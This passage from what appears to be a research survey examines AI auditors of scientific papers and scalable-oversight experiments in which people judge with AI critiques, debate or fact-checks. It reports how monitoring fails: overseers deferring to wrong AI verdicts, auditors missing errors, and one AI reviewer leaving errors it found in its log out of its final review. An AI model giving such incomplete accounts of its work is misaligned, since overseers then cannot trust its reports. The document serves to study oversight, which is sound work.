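Five confirmed flags out of five is encouraging but weak evidence of high precision. If only 55% of the AI's flags were real, all five would be real about one time in 20. Castillo-Ramirez also says he doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers. One reader, Michael Rozynski, commented that the AI could have missed more than expected, because the models learned from a literature that contains mistakes.

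The AI flagged a much smaller share of papers in Castillo-Ramirez's mathematics audit than the 99.2% flagged in Bianchi and colleagues' machine learning audit. Mathematicians may write more carefully, but the difference probably also reflects what each audit counted as an error. Bianchi and colleagues included small inconsistencies, while Castillo-Ramirez describes errors in theorems and proofs.

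In 2024, news outlets warned that black plastic utensils had worrying levels of a flame retardant, but the underlying study contained an arithmetic error, and the true level was a tenth of the safe limit. People found the mistake, then showed that an AI model could have found it in seconds. According to Nature's *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* (2025), this led to the Black Spatula Project, which had analysed about 500 papers by early 2025. The project asks volunteer experts to verify the errors that the models flag.

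heise online's *No more calculation errors?* puts the project's rate of false alarms at around 10%, and the cost at between 15 cents and several dollars per paper. If the 10% is a share of flags, precision was about 90%. If it is a share of sound papers wrongly flagged, precision could be much lower, depending on how many of the papers had errors.

There is less evidence from medicine. Bianchi and colleagues mention a similar study of mathematical errors in 120 neurosurgery papers, by Rohaid Ali and Fatima Mirza, but list it as a manuscript in preparation and give no confirmation rate. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* describes an audit of cancer treatment guidelines using models from Google and OpenAI. The models found a median of 16.5 formal errors per document and some substantive errors that human reviewers had missed, including invalid scoring formulas and wrong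 definitions of tumour stages.

The models in the cancer study looked for errors only when told to act as auditors. When asked to update a guideline instead, they tended to repeat the errors in their sources, and one copied an invalid clinical trial number from a published paper. An AI system that can find a mistake may therefore still repeat it when given a different task.

### Mathematics written by AI

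Some audits examine AI-produced work, which makes them more direct evidence for premise 4 than any audit of human papers. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge flagged 29 errors in Claude Opus's proofs of propositions from Euclid. Two of the paper's authors, both with mathematical training, confirmed 26 of them, or 90%.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI system for checking proofs, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems in mathematics. OpenAI had reviewed the preprints internally before releasing them. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions held after the papers were revised. This result is little evidence of OSVerify's precision, because it doesn't include how many other flags the system raised.

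The same work describes a proof that passed several AI reviews while it was still wrong. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof, OpenAI's Codex reviewed it, and OSVerify then found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found no errors, but OSVerify found another one that invalidated it.

The proof's drafter and the reviewers that missed its flaw were all OpenAI systems, so they may well share blind spots. But OSVerify also runs on leading AI models, and its success may come from a better checking procedure. A user who had stopped after three reviews found no errors would have trusted a broken proof.

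### Errors that formalization exposes

*Formalization* is the translation of a proof into the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, which forces the translator to supply whatever the original left out. This often reveals mistakes, even without AI. In *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, Tan (2026) formalized a number theory paper without help from language models. He found many errors and omissions in its proofs and addressed them all in the formal version.

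AI makes this kind of check much easier. At the author's request, GPT-5.6 Sol worked day and night for eight days to formalize *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) in Lean. By the second day it had found gaps that several independent AI reviews had missed in the arguments for two cases. It then repaired the arguments and their formal versions.

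The AI systems agreed that the argument was sound when they read it as prose, but gaps appeared when one of them had to write it in a form that Lean would accept. A supervisor who can't judge a proof might therefore learn more by requiring a formal version than by asking for another AI opinion.

Even then, the theorem Lean had checked differed slightly from the paper's. A comparison with the manuscript a week later showed that two branches of the main theorem still relied on assumptions the paper did not make, and removing them took further work.

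A failed formalization is also weaker evidence of an error than a counterexample is. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) recounts its author's attempt to prove that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. (In a magic square, every row, column and diagonal has the same sum.) A reviewer had advised the author to formalize the proof. Lean accepted large parts of it, but the last step required an extra assumption that was missing from the manuscript. The submitted proof was incomplete, but the theorem may still be true.

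### What counts as an error

When a program crashes on a reproducer, everyone agrees that something went wrong. But people may agree on every fact about a paper and still disagree about whether it contains an error, because authors leave out much that they expect readers to fill in.

An audit of theorems from *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most prestigious journals in the field, shows how much this matters. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how a team translated 50 theorem statements into Lean by hand and then had Claude and GPT models look for mistakes in the translations. The team reviewed the results:

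| Outcome of the AI audit | Papers |
|---|---|
| No significant issue | 32 |
| Mistake in the team's translation | 11 |
| Assumption missing from the published paper | 7 |

In the last group, the theorem was false as stated, but most of the missing assumptions were trivial, and specialists would probably have supplied them without noticing. One could therefore report either that 14% of these theorems are false or that the audit found few real mathematical mistakes.

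*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a large collection of open problems written in Lean, handles this ambiguity better. It classifies faulty translations, with one category for conventions that a source leaves unstated because it was written for experts, and another for sources that contain a mathematical error or do not state what their authors intended. Only one case, or 0.34%, was in the second category.

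An AI auditor can also demand more than the convention requires, which explains all three false alarms in the Euclid proofs. The AI judge compared the proofs with a longer version by Thomas Heath, which also covers cube numbers, and marked them incomplete for leaving out the cubes. The statement to be proved didn't mention cubes, so the experts overruled the judge.

The problem is worse in fields that rely more on judgement. In November 2026 Casey Handmer announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) replies that many of these are the AI's own errors. It also notes that the 872 errors came from a closer look at only 659 papers. The announcement mentioned 50,000 papers, but nearly all of them got only a quick screening for things like plagiarism and retractions, which found very little.

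Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to examine a few of the AI's claims about papers he knew. The first alleged error on the list concerned a paper on how the chemical make-up of galaxies changes over time. The AI objected to the paper's claim that simulations agreed with observations, arguing that the comparison mixed different ways of calibrating the data. Torrey thought the wording was perhaps generous but backed by evidence, and did not consider it an error. He had no obvious reason to defend the paper, since he had co-written another that criticised the same claim.

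We can't estimate the precision of all 872 claims from a few that were chosen because Torrey knew the papers. But those few suggest why this audit did worse than the one in machine learning. Bianchi and colleagues told their checker to report only mistakes with a clear right answer, while the claim Torrey rejected was about how strongly to word a conclusion.

Running a paper's code may not settle such arguments, because the results can be hard to interpret. 程 reports that in July 2026 a US company used AI agents to try to reproduce the papers chosen for talks at ICML, another machine-learning conference. Of 168 papers, 92 made at least five claims that the agents could test. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in only 34 of these papers, and more than 80% in eight.

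Most of these failures don't show that the papers are wrong. Some came from missing files or outdated software, and four papers depended on AI models that are no longer online. In other cases the agents found a clear contradiction. One paper claimed that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version trained 6.31%. Anyone can verify such a mismatch by counting parameters, without deciding why an experiment failed.

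### Replies and corrections

When curl's maintainers accept a report, they fix the code publicly. Audits of the literature rarely lead to a public correction. Bianchi and colleagues paraphrase their examples, omit the papers' titles, and report no author replies or corrections. The anonymity spares the authors embarrassment, but it also means the people best placed to dispute a flag had no chance to do so.

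Castillo-Ramirez is both auditor and author, so his response to the flag on Theorem 17 is public. He accepts the flag and writes that journals rarely publish corrections.

Errors in preprints are easier to correct. Guan and Yogev added a warning to their cryptography paper as soon as they accepted the AI's objection. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 AI-written manuscripts on unsolved mathematical problems and withdrew three for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The low number of withdrawals is no evidence that the other 719 are sound, because hardly anyone can have read them in a day.

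A false alarm about a paper can do more damage than one about software, which wastes a maintainer's time. Academica's *How AI tools are being used to identify errors in research papers* notes that some researchers worry about harm to reputations. Handmer listed papers by name and called their errors major before Torrey had looked at any of them.

Checking papers before publication would avoid much of this. Castillo-Ramirez suggests that journals offer an AI check when authors submit a paper, and that referees examine any specific objections it raises. An author could then answer a mistaken objection in private, or fix a real error before anyone relied on the result. He would also like each published paper to have a public record of the mistakes people have reported and whether anyone has confirmed or fixed them. Outsiders could use these records to calculate a confirmation rate without relying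 on the auditors' own verdicts.

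## Tests with known errors and what an auditor's silence is worth

If journals ran an AI check on every submission, as Castillo-Ramirez suggests, many papers would pass without objection. How much a pass is worth depends on the auditor's recall, which researchers can measure only on work with known errors. They either plant the errors, as OpenAI did with some of the bugs it used to test CriticGPT, or collect errors that authors later admitted.

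### Tests with planted errors

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted errors in machine-learning papers accepted at ICML 2025. They used a language model, either GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, to list each paper's main claims and then rewrite one or more passages so that a claim no longer held. Filtering out easy errors left 713 altered papers, each with one error. Researchers who examined a sample judged 90% of Gemini's errors and 97% of GPT-5's to be valid scientific errors.

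The auditor read an altered paper and returned up to ten suspicious passages, ranked by importance. Xi and colleagues counted the error as found if any of these matched a passage that the error affected, even if the auditor hadn't explained what was wrong. In late 2025 the best of five models, GPT-5, located 39.1% of the errors within ten guesses, 19.2% within three, and 9% with its first.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, August 2026) reported even lower detection rates. The audit used 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to the ICLR conference. For example, a speed-up of 2.25 times became 2.5 times in one place but not in the results. Evidence elsewhere in the paper contradicted each error, so a careful reader could detect it. Two models wrote ordinary reviews, and an error counted as found only if a review identified both where it was and what was wrong. The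 models found 12.1% of the errors, or 22.2% when the prompt also told them to cross-check the paper's claims. With the ordinary prompt, neither model ever noticed a reversed trend, such as a statement that accuracy falls when the tables show it rising. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described them anyway.

These results are weak evidence about the best current auditors, because Alharbi tested only two older models that anyone can download, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. Newer models find far more. In June 2026, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues published results for six models in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*. They planted errors in papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics, and counted an error as found only if a comment quoted the altered passage and described the same mistake. GPT-5.5 found the most, 71.6% of the errors, when run inside OpenAIReview,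 a program that has the model read a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary of definitions and claims. The same model found 59.8% when it reviewed the whole paper at once. GPT-5.5 also got the best score in Litvak's test in June, finding 71 of 100 errors in psychology papers.

In November, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, published a test with 357 planted errors in 30 recent preprints, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. They gave three models either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of instructions on what to check:

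| Errors found | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

Recall therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the kind of paper. Someone who knew only that "a leading AI model" had passed a machine-learning paper could not tell whether it would have caught 11% of such errors or 81%. None of these tests covers GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, so the best current auditors probably miss fewer errors than the tested models did.

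High recall can also come with false alarms. Zubeldia and colleagues gave the auditors unaltered copies of the same papers and had AI judges and automatic checks assess the flags. For most systems, under 10% of the flags were clearly wrong, but among the leading systems' mathematical flags, 30% were clearly wrong in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. On *SciReview*, a benchmark in which human experts planted the errors, GPT-5.4 found 62% of the errors on average, but its score fell to 10% when a single false alarm was enough to fail a run.

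Some kinds of error escape every auditor. Together, the systems in Litvak's psychology test found 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the details of the study's pre-registration and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. Without this information, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported the ones that worked.

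### How people do on such tests

Few of these tests measure human reviewers on the same items. FindTheFlaws, by Recchia and colleagues, is an exception, although it uses worked answers to difficult questions instead of whole papers. An auditor has to identify the same error that an expert had described. The best scores come from models released by spring 2025:

| Material | Best model | Human experts |
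|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 80% | 34% (one clinician) |
| Answers about surgery, sentence by sentence | 82% | 85% (majority of three clinicians) |
| Answers about Lojban, an invented language | 87% | 87% (one expert) |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 77% | 60% |
| The same, but with the right verdict for the wrong reason | 40% | 26% |

The gap in the medical row is large, but one clinician is a weak baseline. An AI model also decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error, and it may have favoured descriptions written in an AI's style. In the surgery row, where three clinicians voted, the model had no advantage.

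The last row matters most for oversight. People and models both did badly when an argument reached the correct conclusion through faulty reasoning, perhaps because the correct conclusion gave them no reason to look harder. Experts also disagreed about these cases, so some of the low scores may be due to an unclear answer key.

Recchia and colleagues had no human scores for the mathematics and science questions, so they instead gave OpenAI's o3 the correct solution alongside the flawed one and asked it to find the first error. On the science questions, o3 matched the experts 79% of the time, compared with 69% for the best model working without the solution. Even an auditor that knows the right answer may therefore not score 100% on such a test.

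*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises an older trial at a medical journal that tested reviewers on a whole paper. The organisers put eight weaknesses into a manuscript. The 221 reviewers found an average of two, a recall of 25%, and 16% of them found none. The trial used different material from the AI tests, but it suggests that ordinary peer review is not a demanding standard to beat.

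An AI auditor with higher recall can still miss things that people would see. The AAAI-26 conference gave each of 22,977 submissions an AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which 49.4% of responding reviewers and chairs agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and 46.6% agreed that it had raised concerns a human would have had trouble finding. The survey collected opinions about the reviews and did not count errors, and respondents may not be typical.

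### Errors that authors admitted

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, built a test called SPOT from errors that nobody had planted. They searched withdrawn preprints and PubPeer, a website where readers criticise published papers, and kept only errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged. This left 91 errors in 83 papers. Of these errors, 59 had led to corrections and 32 to retractions.

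In May 2025 the best model, o3, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. Its true precision could be higher, because Son and colleagues counted every flag outside their list of known errors as a false alarm. But experts who checked the flags on a few of the papers found only one real error missing from the list, a wrong unit.

Detection rates differed greatly between kinds of error, which the averages don't show. In four attempts, o3 found about 63% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images. GPT-4.1, a weaker model overall, found 44% of the duplicated images.

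Chance also strongly affects which errors a model finds. In a typical single run, o3 found 18.4% of the errors, but it found 37.8% when Son and colleagues combined four runs. It was therefore able to find many of the errors it missed in a single run, but a user who ran it only once could not have known that.

One of the withdrawn papers, on the geometry of configuration spaces, had a gap in the core arguments for two of its theorems. Both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged problems only in Section 3, the one part the gap did not affect, and an expert found their objections mistaken. A reader who relied on either model would have doubted that section and accepted the flawed arguments.

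### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

o3's 21% on natural errors and GPT-5.5's 71% on planted ones are not directly comparable, because the models are about a year apart. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, make a better comparison by giving both kinds to one system, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. They planted 1,164 contradictions in copies of 257 AI papers. The system found more than 70% of those that contradicted a paper's main claims, but only 16% of the errors that had led authors to withdraw their preprints. Under a looser rule, which also accepted similar complaints, it found 26%.

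The kind of error doesn't explain all of this gap. The withdrawn papers were mostly in mathematics and physics, while Teo and colleagues had designed their system for machine learning. The 70% also covers only the most serious contradictions and counts a success if any of four reviews found the error. Authors' explanations for withdrawing a paper can also be too vague to score against. One author withdrew a paper "due to a flaw in Lemma 9", and the system had flagged Lemmas 7 and 9 as not convincingly established. The strict rule counted this as a miss. The system might have found the actual flaw, or just raised a doubt that a reviewer can raise about any difficult lemma.

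Planted errors are still likely to be easier to detect than authors' own mistakes. Human raters thought that 34% of a sample of Teo and colleagues' planted contradictions did not fit the neighbouring sentences, so an auditor might notice the mismatch without understanding the science. A planted error also usually contradicts the rest of the paper, which was written around the correct version. Authors who make a mistake themselves tend to build on it, so the rest of the paper may be consistent with the error.

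Natural tests have the opposite bias. They contain errors that authors, and often referees, missed at first, so they leave out the easy mistakes that authors fix before anyone else reads the paper. But natural errors are not always hard for AI to find. The flawed medical answers in FindTheFlaws contain mistakes that AI models made unprompted, and the best auditor identified 80% of them. That may be the most relevant result here for overseeing AI work, although a short exam answer is much easier to check than a research paper.

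Test designers also decide how hard planted errors are. The errors in Litvak's first set were so basic that the models found nearly all of them, and he replaced them with subtler ones. Xi and colleagues had a fresh copy of the model that planted each error search for it, and they discarded the errors it found. At that step, GPT-5 found 53% of the remaining errors it had planted, and Gemini found 47% of its own. The 39.1% is therefore GPT-5's recall on errors that a capable model had already missed once, and it would have been higher without this filter.

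When a model plants the errors, it might choose ones that it is bad at finding. The results in *FLAWS* aren't good evidence of this. GPT-5 found 44.0% of the errors that Gemini had planted and only 30.9% of its own, but all the other models also did worse on GPT-5's errors. DeepSeek's model, for example, found 39% of Gemini's errors and 28% of GPT-5's, and Gemini found 23% of its own and 14% of GPT-5's. GPT-5's errors were harder, perhaps because GPT-5 had removed more of the easy ones.

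Nguyen and colleagues worry about the reverse, that models plant the sort of mistake models notice, which would make recall look too high. In their test, one AI model wrote the errors and another screened them. People then checked 40 of the planted errors and judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not errors. Planted errors that aren't really errors make recall look too low, because an auditor is marked down for not reporting them. If about 83% of the planted errors were valid, a perfect auditor would score about 83%, almost exactly the six models' combined score.

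So recall measured on planted errors could overestimate or underestimate recall in real work. The only direct comparison, by Teo and colleagues, suggests an overestimate is more likely.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose that 30% of papers contain a serious error, and that an auditor finds 60% of these errors, roughly the recall of Bianchi and colleagues' checker, and raises no false alarms. Out of 1,000 papers, 300 are flawed. The auditor flags 180 of these and passes the other 120, along with all 700 sound papers. Of the 820 papers it passes, 120 are flawed, so a pass lowers the chance that a paper contains a serious error from 30% to about 15%.

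With 95% recall, the auditor would pass only 15 flawed papers among 715, or about 2%. The same calculation for other values gives:

| Recall | Flawed papers passed, out of 300 | Chance that a passed paper is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 21% (o3 on SPOT) | 237 | 25% |
| 60% | 120 | 15% |
| 80% | 60 | 8% |
| 95% | 15 | 2% |
| 99% | 3 | 0.4% |

In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and a share *f* of sound papers wrongly flagged, the chance that a passed paper is flawed is

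*b*(1 − *r*) / (*b*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)).

False alarms hardly affect the chance that a passed paper is flawed. If the auditor with 60% recall also wrongly flagged 5% of the sound papers, that chance would still be about 15%. Cautious prompts that reduce false alarms but also lower recall therefore make flags more trustworthy and passes less so. A journal that wants to know which papers it can stop worrying about should prefer an auditor with higher recall, even if it raises more false alarms.

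A paper that passes can also have a low chance of error mainly because its authors rarely make errors. If only 1% of papers were flawed before the audit, the auditor with 60% recall would leave a risk of 0.4%, the same as in the last row of the table. The base rate for AI-written work may be much higher or lower than for human papers, so anyone applying these figures to it has to estimate that rate first.

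Small risks also add up. Suppose a supervisor accepts 100 papers that the auditor with 95% recall has passed. If the papers are independent, the chance that all of them are sound is about 12%. Those odds might be acceptable for a reading list, but not for 100 safety-critical changes to a program when one bad change could cause serious harm.

All of this assumes the supervisor knows the auditor's real recall. If a test with planted errors measures recall at 70%, the calculated risk after a pass is 11%. But if the auditor catches only 26% of natural errors, as in Teo and colleagues' looser count, the actual risk is 24%, and the audit has achieved very little.

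Several auditors find more errors than one, but their misses overlap. The six models in Nguyen and colleagues' test together found 83.3% of the planted errors, but would have found over 99% if they had missed errors independently. Invalid planted errors could explain much of the shortfall, as could shared blind spots or errors that are hard for every model. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a finding that nine AI judges were equivalent to only about two independent ones.

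A person can check a flag by reading the flagged passage, but to confirm a pass they would have to search the whole paper for errors, which is the work they wanted the auditor to do. The main exception is a machine-checked proof.

A record of what an auditor did can make its silence more informative. Zubeldia and colleagues let the coding agent Claude Code download the papers that a preprint cited, but according to its logs, it never did. Its silence about a citation was therefore weak evidence that the cited paper supported the claim. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, has to open the cited papers. It found 47% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%. Its silence therefore deserves more trust, though it still missed over half of the errors.

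An AI reviewer's working log may include an error that its final review omits. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that mentioned only 27% of planted reasoning errors in its reviews, the best result among the systems compared. It had identified some of the others in its working log but left them out of the final review.

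## Experiments on people who judge with the help of AI critiques

An AI auditor can find most of the errors in a piece of work and still not help the person who reads its critiques, because that person may dismiss correct critiques, accept false ones, or stop checking anything the auditor didn't mention. Researchers have to compare the judgments people make with and without AI help to test premise 3, that AI critique adds information that human review lacks.

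Averages can hide the result that matters most for oversight. Suppose AI help raises a person's accuracy by *g* percentage points when the AI is right and lowers it by *l* points when the AI is wrong. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, the overall change is

*pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*.

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and its critiques raise people's accuracy by 10 points when it is right and lower it by 40 points when it is wrong. Average accuracy rises by 5 points (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40), even though people have become far worse at catching the AI's mistakes. The most informative experiments therefore report results separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong.

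### Critiques of summaries

In 2022 Saunders and colleagues asked paid labellers to find as many flaws as they could in short summaries of stories and articles. Some labellers saw eight critiques written by a language model, and others saw none. Each summary came from the model, from a person doing their best, or from a person who had deliberately hidden a flaw in it.

Labellers who had help from AI critiques found about 50% more flaws. They criticised 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% without help. The misleading summaries allowed a stricter test, because the people who wrote them knew what the hidden flaw was. Labellers found that flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without.

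To check whether the labellers had simply accepted whatever the model suggested, the people who had written the misleading summaries judged whether each critique was valid. They judged 71% of critiques valid from labellers with help and 73% from labellers without it, so precision hardly changed. But with help, labellers wrote more valid critiques per summary, up from 0.62 to 0.96, and also more invalid ones, up from roughly 0.23 to 0.39.

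OpenAI acknowledged that the task was not hard, since people understand summaries well and need only about ten minutes to evaluate one. Most of the additional flaws were minor.

Finding more flaws doesn't guarantee a better judgment, either. In an earlier experiment, Saunders and colleagues asked people to choose the better of two answers, and counted a choice as correct if it matched the consensus of five unassisted people. Critiques written by people improved accuracy significantly, but the improvement from the model's critiques was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers dropped this design because detecting an effect would have taken too much labelling. The null result, reported in an appendix, deserves more attention than it gets, because people compare answers in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

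### CriticGPT

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT to review code, using subtle bugs that contractors had inserted into code written by ChatGPT. One program, for example, was supposed to create several separate empty lists. A contractor changed it to create several references to the *same* list, so that adding an item to one would add it to all of them.

The contractor then described the bug as if they had caught it in a review, and checked that an existing AI critic missed it at least once in three attempts. Next, they rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used these ratings to train CriticGPT by reinforcement learning from human feedback.

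People rating critiques of unfamiliar code may just prefer the one that sounds more expert. Planting a bug and telling raters about it let them check whether each critique caught it. When McAleese and colleagues used only unaltered code, raters agreed less with each other, and the critics trained on their ratings were worse.

The researchers compared CriticGPT with the contractors who reviewed code for OpenAI. These reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did. The reviewers wrote fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved. McAleese and colleagues think some people could surely have beaten the models.

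Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 63% of comparisons on natural errors, which ChatGPT had made unprompted. The alternatives were critiques written by people, according to the paper's abstract, but critiques written by ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024). If the announcement is right, the 63% shows that the training improved the model, but not that the model beat people. People had already caught all of these natural errors, so the result can't show that CriticGPT finds what people miss.

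Better evidence for that comes from ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem in one of them, another person read the answer along with the critique. In 24% of these cases, that person decided the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters without critiques gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

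The gap between 24% and 6% overstates how much the critiques improved people's judgment. The first group contained only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which are more likely to be bad. If it flagged a quarter of all the "flawless" answers, for example, the confirmed problems would be 6% of the total, which is no more than a second rater finds alone. The critiques may also have persuaded some raters to give low ratings that the answers didn't deserve. The experiment does show that CriticGPT can direct people to answers that deserve another look.

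McAleese and colleagues also tested people working with CriticGPT. Each reviewer received a form already filled in with CriticGPT's comments. Reviewers often kept or deleted these comments, and less often added their own. Their critiques were more complete than those people wrote alone, and about as complete as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than those people wrote alone.

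The human therefore mainly filtered out false alarms. Supporters of AI critique hope for this division of labour, but people still accepted some of the false alarms. OpenAI acknowledged that its trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing a hallucinated problem.

### Completeness against invented problems

CriticGPT faces the usual trade-off between recall and precision, but McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance without retraining it. Each critique consists of passages quoted from the code, with a comment on each. A search procedure forces the model to quote and comment on further passages, generates 28 samples in all, and keeps the critique with the highest value of

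*r* + *λh*,

where *r* is its predicted rating, *h* is the number of passages it criticises, and *λ* is a setting that the user chooses.

Suppose one critique makes two comments and has a predicted rating of 1.0, while another makes five comments and has a predicted rating of 0.7. With *λ* = 0, the shorter critique scores higher, 1.0 to 0.7. With *λ* = 0.2, which adds 0.2 per comment, the longer one scores higher, 1.7 to 1.4. Raising *λ* therefore produces longer critiques, which contain more real bugs but also more invented ones. The usual setting for CriticGPT produced about four comments per critique.

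Reviewers working with CriticGPT achieved a better balance than the AI reached alone at any setting. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting is best for training, because they considered it too expensive to collect data and train a separate model at each setting to compare them. They assumed that catching more bugs leads to better-trained models, but noted that critics might also introduce new biases into people's ratings.

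### Non-experts who check a model's answers

CriticGPT's reviewers were programmers judging short programs, but scalable oversight is meant to help supervisors who may know much less about the work they judge. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied people in that position. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave each of them 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban.

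For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and revised their estimates. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes and revised their estimates again. Half of the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to research to check its answer.

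The suggestions didn't help. Participants who received them answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 itself was right 75% of the time, so after as much as 16 hours of research each, participants did no better than if they had accepted all of its answers.

Researching GPT-4's answers made people more confident even in the wrong ones, although their confidence rose less than it did for the right ones. Many participants took the absence of contrary evidence as confirmation. One, stuck on a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". But a non-expert's search misses much of the contrary evidence that exists, so finding none should have raised their confidence very little.

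This experiment tested fairly weak help. GPT-4 suggested questions to investigate, not critiques that named a specific error. On the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Recchia and colleagues say their result shows little about stronger methods.

A smaller preliminary experiment also tested one-turn debates, with 192 people questioning GPT-3.5 about similar problems. The model alone was right 75% of the time, more often than the people who were supposed to be checking it. Those who talked to it were right 69% of the time, and those who also read its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time.

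These results seem to conflict with those of Bowman and colleagues, whose participants in 2022 answered questions better with a model's help than either they or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the earlier data and suggest that part of this success can be explained by a simple strategy of answering the question yourself if you know the answer and otherwise trusting the model. If a person knows 30% of the answers and the model is right on 75% of the rest, this strategy gets 30% + 0.75 × 70% = 82.5% of the questions right without the person evaluating any arguments.

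On the earlier experiment's factual questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 on average, against 5.6). That fits the explanation, although people may also talk longer about harder questions. The reanalysis found no such pattern in the experiment's other task, answering questions about a long story. The strategy is useful in daily life but provides little oversight, since it fails wherever the model knows more than the person.

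### What people do when the AI is wrong

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warned that a person given a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which would defeat the purpose of having a person check. Later that year, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at the same company tested how much the form of the help matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), they asked people to decide whether sentences written by the AI model Gemini were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict, and different groups saw different parts of this output.

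The analysis focused on 280 sentences for which the AI fact-checker had low confidence. It was right about only 60.5% of them, so the researchers could see what people did both when it was right and when it was wrong.

When the AI was right, people who saw the quotations, reasoning and verdict were 86% accurate, compared with 71.3% for people without help. But they did significantly worse than unassisted people when the AI was wrong. By the formula at the start of this section, a loss of about 23 points on the sentences the AI got wrong would cancel the gain, and this form of help produced no significant improvement overall.

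The best results came from leaving out the AI's reasoning and verdict:

| Accuracy | No help | Search results and quotations only |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI's verdict was right | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| When the AI's verdict was wrong | 61.5% | 64.0% |

The gain in the first row is statistically significant. The difference in the second row could be chance, but there was no sign of harm. Even when the AI's verdict was wrong, the passages it quoted may have been useful, and people may have drawn the right conclusion from evidence that the AI misread.

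People with this help also improved on the AI's performance. The AI alone judged 87.7% of the full set of 1,918 sentences correctly. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when Jain and colleagues replaced the AI's verdicts on the uncertain sentences with the majority vote of people who had quotations, and to 89.3% when they used the votes of unassisted people instead. This is some of the best evidence for premise 3, since people and AI together did better than either alone, and the help added to the gain.

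### One advocate or two

A single critique gives only one side of the case. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a second AI argues the other side. Participants first chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical development. For example, one pair concerned whether American policy in the 1970s restricted existing supersonic flights or only ended some unsuccessful research.

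In one group, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements. In another, a single copy argued for either the true statement or the false one, and the participant could ask it questions. Everyone then chose again.

| | One advocate (80 people) | Two opposing advocates (92 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 51.3% | 41.3% |
| Right after | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Share of initially wrong people who were corrected | 41% | 35% |
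| Share of initially right people who were misled | 44% | 11% |
| Average confidence, before and after | 57 → 73 | 58 → 68 |

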